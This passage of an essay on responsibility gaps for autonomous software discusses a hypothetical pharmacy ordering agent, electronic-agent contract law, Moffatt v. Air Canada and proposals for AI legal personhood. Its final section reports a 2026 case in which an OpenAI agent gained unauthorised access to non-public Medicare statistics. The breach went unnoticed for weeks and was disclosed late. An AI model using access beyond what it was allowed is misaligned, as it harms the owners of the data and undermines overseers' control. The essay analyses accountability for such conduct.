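Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, the same person has to understand both the system and her own responsibility. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but think only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that nobody meets the condition, so there is a responsibility gap. That conclusion seems too quick, because the programmers should have explained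 the limits and the commanders should have asked about them. Both may have failed in duties like those of the designers and the pilot, and they could be responsible for the misunderstanding and so, at least partly, for its consequences.

The tracking condition also leaves a lot to judgement, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept, because someone has to decide whose reasons are relevant and how reliably the system must respond to them. Control also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war may have full control over it, and he is culpable because of that control.

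### An hour to object but no chance to check

Under setting 2, the pharmacist's power to cancel an order may not be enough to make her answerable for a wrong one. She has an hour to cancel each order, but suppose the agent sends her 60 in the same hour. A proper check takes four minutes, so she has time for 15. Her screen shows the drug, quantity and supplier, but not the forecast behind the order. She never reaches the order for the wrong batch, and it goes through.

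The pharmacist could have cancelled any one order, but she couldn't have checked them all. Matthias observes that people can't supervise a machine that works too fast for them or has better information than they do. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, she resembles a person who presses a button when a light comes on. Tracing responsibility leads to the managers who gave her 60 orders an hour and to the supplier who left the forecast off the screen.

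But the pharmacist would share the responsibility if she had known for months that she couldn't keep up and had told nobody, because she should have made sure that the system let her do her job. If she had told her managers and they had done nothing, they would have much more to answer for than she would.

The hospital might even have more control under setting 3, where nobody approves the orders. Some writers on autonomous weapons hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while others think proper planning can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with the latter that the person in control needn't be close to the act in time, but they doubt that existing military procedures ensure control. The table applies their conditions to several versions of the hospital case.

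| Setting | Circumstances | Who has most to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The pharmacist gets five orders an hour, with forecasts, and doesn't look at them | The pharmacist |
| 2 | She gets 60 orders an hour, without forecasts | The managers and the supplier |
| 3 | The managers tested the software on unusual months and let it order only drugs with steady demand | The managers, who may have a good justification |
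| 3 | The supplier knew that the software failed in unusual months and hid this | The supplier |
| 3 | The supplier assumed that a pharmacist would check the orders, and the managers assumed that nobody had to | Nobody meets the tracing condition, though both should have asked |

Limiting the software to drugs with steady demand simplifies its environment, so the software doesn't have to improve. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest the same approach for self-driving cars. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful control if it has a lane separate from them.

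### Software that makes contracts

Courts can require someone to pay without deciding who deserves blame. A hospital may owe a supplier for drugs that its software ordered by mistake, even if everyone there took care. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but legal liability doesn't always require control or foresight.

Every US state except New York has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. It recognises "electronic agents", which are programs or other automated means that people use to start an action, or respond to electronic records, without anyone reviewing or acting on the matter. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew what they had done or read the terms.

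The electronic agent isn't a party to the contract. The Act's official comment describes it as a tool with no will of its own, and holds the person who uses it responsible for the results. In ordinary legal usage, an agent is a person who acts for someone else and owes that person duties, as an estate agent does, but an electronic agent has no duties to anyone. Five years before Matthias's paper, the drafters anticipated that programs might learn from experience and change their own instructions, and they left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

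Under this definition, whether the pharmacy agent counts as an electronic agent depends on its setting. At setting 1, the pharmacist places the order on the hospital's behalf, while at setting 3 the software places it as an electronic agent. The hospital owes the supplier the same amount in both cases.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law took a similar approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024). Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the model law attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to carry them out. Suppose the pharmacy agent orders 40,000 boxes instead of 40. The supplier couldn't rely on the order if the hospital could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, this. Whether the order was foreseeable can therefore affect which party bears the loss, but the software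 is never liable. The model law has legal force only in countries that have enacted it.

### The defence that the machine acted alone

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline came close to arguing that its chatbot should be held responsible for its own answers. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The answer was that he could apply for the reduction after travelling. The airline's actual policy didn't allow this, and Air Canada refused to refund him.

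British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, understood Air Canada to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts.

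Under California's Assembly Bill 316, passed in 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that it autonomously caused the harm the claimant alleges. They can still raise other defences and present evidence about causation, foreseeability or someone else's fault.

The statute therefore doesn't make them liable for everything an AI system does. A hospital in California could not defend itself by arguing that its software acted alone, but it could argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the error. The court could then ask how the hospital tested and supervised the software. This distinction seems sensible, since the software acted alone only because the hospital chose to let it.

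### Electronic persons and corporations

In February 2017, the European Parliament passed a nonbinding resolution asking the European Commission to consider creating, in the long run, a status of "electronic persons" for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots. Robots with this status would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, and the Commission never proposed the status.

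In 2020, the European Parliament adopted a resolution stating that AI systems have no legal personality. The European Commission later proposed a directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by its defects. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

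Some US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Their laws also exclude animals and inanimate objects. Such a law settles what rights and duties something can have in court, but not whether it is a moral agent, since even a newborn baby, who can't do wrong, is a legal person.

A legal person doesn't have to be human. Corporations can own property, make contracts and be sued in their own names. This works partly because a corporation has assets, so someone who wins a case against it can collect the money. It also acts through people, who can sign its contracts, appear in court and explain what happened. Sanctions affect it because a fine or the loss of a licence matters to people who can change what it does. Courts can sometimes also punish its directors personally.

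A legislature could copy some of this for the pharmacy agent. It could require the hospital to put £100,000 into an account in the software's name and appoint a person to represent the software in court. But if a wrong batch caused £2 million of harm and only the software were liable, the patient would receive £100,000, and the hospital and the supplier would not have to pay the other £1.9 million. Companies create a similar problem when they put risky work into a subsidiary with few assets. Compulsory insurance would protect the patient better, and software, like a car, can be insured without being a legal person. The 2017 resolution also proposed compulsory insurance for robots.

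Sanctions that work on organizations are even harder to apply to software. A fine can lead a hospital to change its procedures because people there can understand what it did wrong, but the pharmacy agent contains no such people. Engineers could program the agent to avoid fines, but they could retrain it just as well without a court. Making the software a legal person would let claimants sue it, but would not add anyone who could answer for what it did.

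### Whom Australia questioned

In June 2026, an agent from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, gained unauthorised access to non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the agent was researching public medical spending. OpenAI called the incident unintentional and found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company learned of the breach in August but didn't notify the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address.

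Australian institutions directed their questions at people. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's head, Sam Altman. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026), a Senate inquiry sent written requests to appear to Altman and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. Altman declined to appear before another parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, so it questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who began with an apology. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also examined the government's own conduct, using emails and text messages to trace delays in Canberra.

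OpenAI is itself an artificial person, and it could answer only because it had someone like Kwon to send. Its agents' records were useful as evidence. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company was using AI models to review around 50 petabytes of data on possible incidents of this kind. But Kwon also apologised and promised to do better, which records can't do.

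Much of the questioning was about decisions that people had made themselves. Kwon agreed that OpenAI should have told the affected organisations much sooner, and explained that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. There is no responsibility gap here, because people at the company knew about the breach for weeks and chose when to report it.

The breach itself is closer to what Matthias described, since OpenAI says nobody intended what the agent did. But people had decided how to test the agent and how closely to watch it, and they took about two months to notice what it had done. They can still be judged on whether they took reasonable care, even if they couldn't have predicted this particular act.

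A responsibility gap is most likely in criminal law because, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note, it typically requires conditions such as knowledge and intention. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese didn't directly answer a journalist who asked in November whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law.

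His government has accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, including one to consider reforming the criminal law. One option is a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when an AI model engages in harmful conduct and the company responsible for developing it didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors could focus on the company's precautions, without having to prove that anyone intended or predicted what the agent did. What counts as reasonable would presumably depend on how much the company let its agents do alone.

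The government also plans to create an AI regulator and to make companies report such breaches. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a reporting law, and acknowledged that notification was currently voluntary. The government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027.
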